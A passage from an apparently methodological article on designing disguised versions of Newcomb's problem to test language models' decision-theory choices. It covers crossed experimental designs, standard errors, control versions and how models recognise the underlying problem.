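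A disguised version of Newcomb's problem is therefore an isomorph only if its payoffs match the original's and the player's choice provides the same evidence about the hidden amount, given everything the player knows.

In the early 2026 test, all the models that gave an answer chose to one-box and to smoke. These choices are consistent under the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, and under evidential decision theory with the tickle defence. But an evaluator who took the medical story for a true disguise of Newcomb's problem could wrongly conclude that the models had reversed their choice. Cooper notes an exception to this pattern: on one question equivalent to a version of the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although both theories favour smoking there.

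### Versions with an agreed answer

Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer, but small changes can give it one:

| Version | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| $300 and $100, 90 percent accuracy, box filled beforehand | One box | Both |
| $300 and $100, 60 percent accuracy, box filled beforehand | Both | Both |
| $300 and $100, box filled after the choice, to match it | One box | One box |

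These versions are payoff-changing controls. A model that takes one box at both 90 and 60 percent accuracy may be repeating a remembered answer. A model that takes both boxes even when someone fills the closed box after seeing the choice is making a mistake under either theory. The evaluator should run these versions with both the familiar surface and the new one.

Kundu and colleagues' experiment suggests testing more than two levels of predictor accuracy. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 percent. Cooperating with a similar player resembles one-boxing, because your choice is evidence of what the other player will do. Six of the models never cooperated at 0 percent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every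 level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity but never at 100 percent.

If the test had used only two levels, 0 and 100 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have looked as unresponsive as GPT-5.4 mini. Each rate is based on only ten answers, so a rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Three of the models also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Similarly, just mentioning a prediction might influence a model's choice in Newcomb's problem, whatever the stated accuracy.

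### Crossing the four changes

The action names, setting and payoffs are each either familiar or new, and the option order puts either one-boxing or two-boxing first. All combinations of these give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, or cells. With 100 independent answers per cell, the experiment needs 1,600 answers.

Every answer contributes to all four comparisons. To measure the effect of the names, for example, the evaluator compares the 800 answers with ONE and TWO with the 800 answers with letters. Both groups contain the same mix of orders, amounts and settings. If the one-boxing rate is near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is

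√(0.25/800 + 0.25/800) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. That gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points. Each cell's own rate has a standard error of up to 5 points.

The main advantage of crossing is that it can reveal interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose a model recognises Newcomb's problem from either the names or the boxes and then gives the one-box answer it remembers. Its one-boxing rates might be:

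| | Boxes | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| ONE and TWO | 95% | 95% |
| H and Q | 95% | 60% |

An evaluator who changes one thing at a time would get 95 percent with new names in the original setting and 95 percent with the original names in a new setting, so neither change would seem to matter. An evaluator who makes the changes cumulatively, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did, would find a drop of 35 points but attribute it to whichever change came last.

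The crossed design includes all four combinations. New names have no effect with boxes but lower the rate by 35 points in the factory, so the average drop of 17.5 points doesn't describe either setting. The evaluator can measure the interaction by subtracting one effect from the other. Each of the four rates in the table would come from 400 answers, so the interaction would have a standard error of about 5 points.

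The evaluator can also draw new names, a new order, a new multiplier and a new setting for every answer. This covers far more versions, but most exact combinations occur only once or not at all. The evaluator therefore can't learn much about any one combination, but can still test whether new names generally have a larger effect in new settings, provided that some answers use the familiar names and the boxes.

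Here is how the designs compare with 1,600 answers each:

| Design | Answers per version | Standard error for one change | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time, five versions | 320 | 4.0 points | None |
| Cumulative changes, five versions | 320 | 4.0 points | None |
| Crossed, sixteen versions | 100 | 2.5 points | Yes, including for specific versions |
| New draw for every answer, half familiar and half new | Often one or none | About 2.5 points or more | Yes, but only between types of change |

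Changing one thing at a time would take 4,000 answers to match the crossed design's precision. It is still a reasonable choice for a quick pilot, or when some combinations would make no sense.

The best design for most purposes keeps the 16 cells, but whenever a cell calls for new names, new amounts or a new setting, a program draws them from a prepared list. The results then show how the changes interact without depending on one pair of letters or one multiplier.

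### Why the factory is not enough

As with the prisoner's dilemma, an evaluator can learn little about disguised versions in general from one story, however many answers they collect. If one-boxing rates vary between settings as much as cooperation rates did in the earlier example, spreading the 800 answers over 20 stories instead of using only the factory story would reduce the standard error of the average from about 20 points to 4.8.

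Writing 20 stories for Newcomb's problem is difficult because each needs someone who predicts the player's choice, a hidden amount that depends on the prediction and a smaller amount that the player can always take as well. A hotel might hold rooms for a tour company if it expects the company not to book elsewhere, or a port might reserve a crane for a ship if it expects the ship not to use its own. The evaluator should reject any story in which the prediction merely reflects a trait that the player can observe, because it would then be another version of the smoking lesion.

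### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, since a failure early on can make later results useless:

1. Compare every story with the list of conditions, and ask someone who doesn't know the purpose to write out the possible amounts.
2. Check in new sessions that the model can state what each choice pays when the closed box, or the line in the factory story, provides the large amount and when it provides nothing.
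3. Ask in other new sessions whether the prompt is a version of a well-known problem, using foils that include the smoking lesion.
4. Run the versions with an agreed answer.
5. Run the 16 cells, and use an equivalence test before claiming that a change had no effect.

If the model misreads the amounts, the evaluator should rewrite the prompt before continuing. No fair disguise, however, will reliably stop the model from recognizing the problem. In a sample from *Kimi Likes Causal Decision Theory More After RL*, Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The prompt described the players as vendors and called the actions HOLD and SLASH. Kimi began its reasoning by calling the game a classic prisoner's dilemma and later compared it with Newcomb's problem, which the prompt apparently never mentioned.

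If recognition survives, the evaluator can still publish the results, along with:

- how often the reasoning traces named Newcomb's problem in each version, and how often the model identified it when asked, with the false-alarm rate
- the one-boxing rate in each of the 16 cells, with the number of invalid and unfinished replies
- the average effect of each change and the interactions between changes, with confidence intervals
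- the results of the comprehension questions and the versions with an agreed answer
- the one-boxing rate in runs whose traces named the problem and in runs whose traces didn't
- every prompt, the rejected stories and the reasons for rejecting them, the model version, the temperature and the reasoning setting

Suppose the model names Newcomb's problem in 80 percent of the factory runs, takes one box in 90 percent of them, and switches to taking both boxes when the amounts are $300 and $100 and the accuracy falls to 60 percent. The evaluator can conclude that the model usually recognised the problem and that its choice still depended on the numbers, but not that it would have taken one box without having read about Newcomb's problem.
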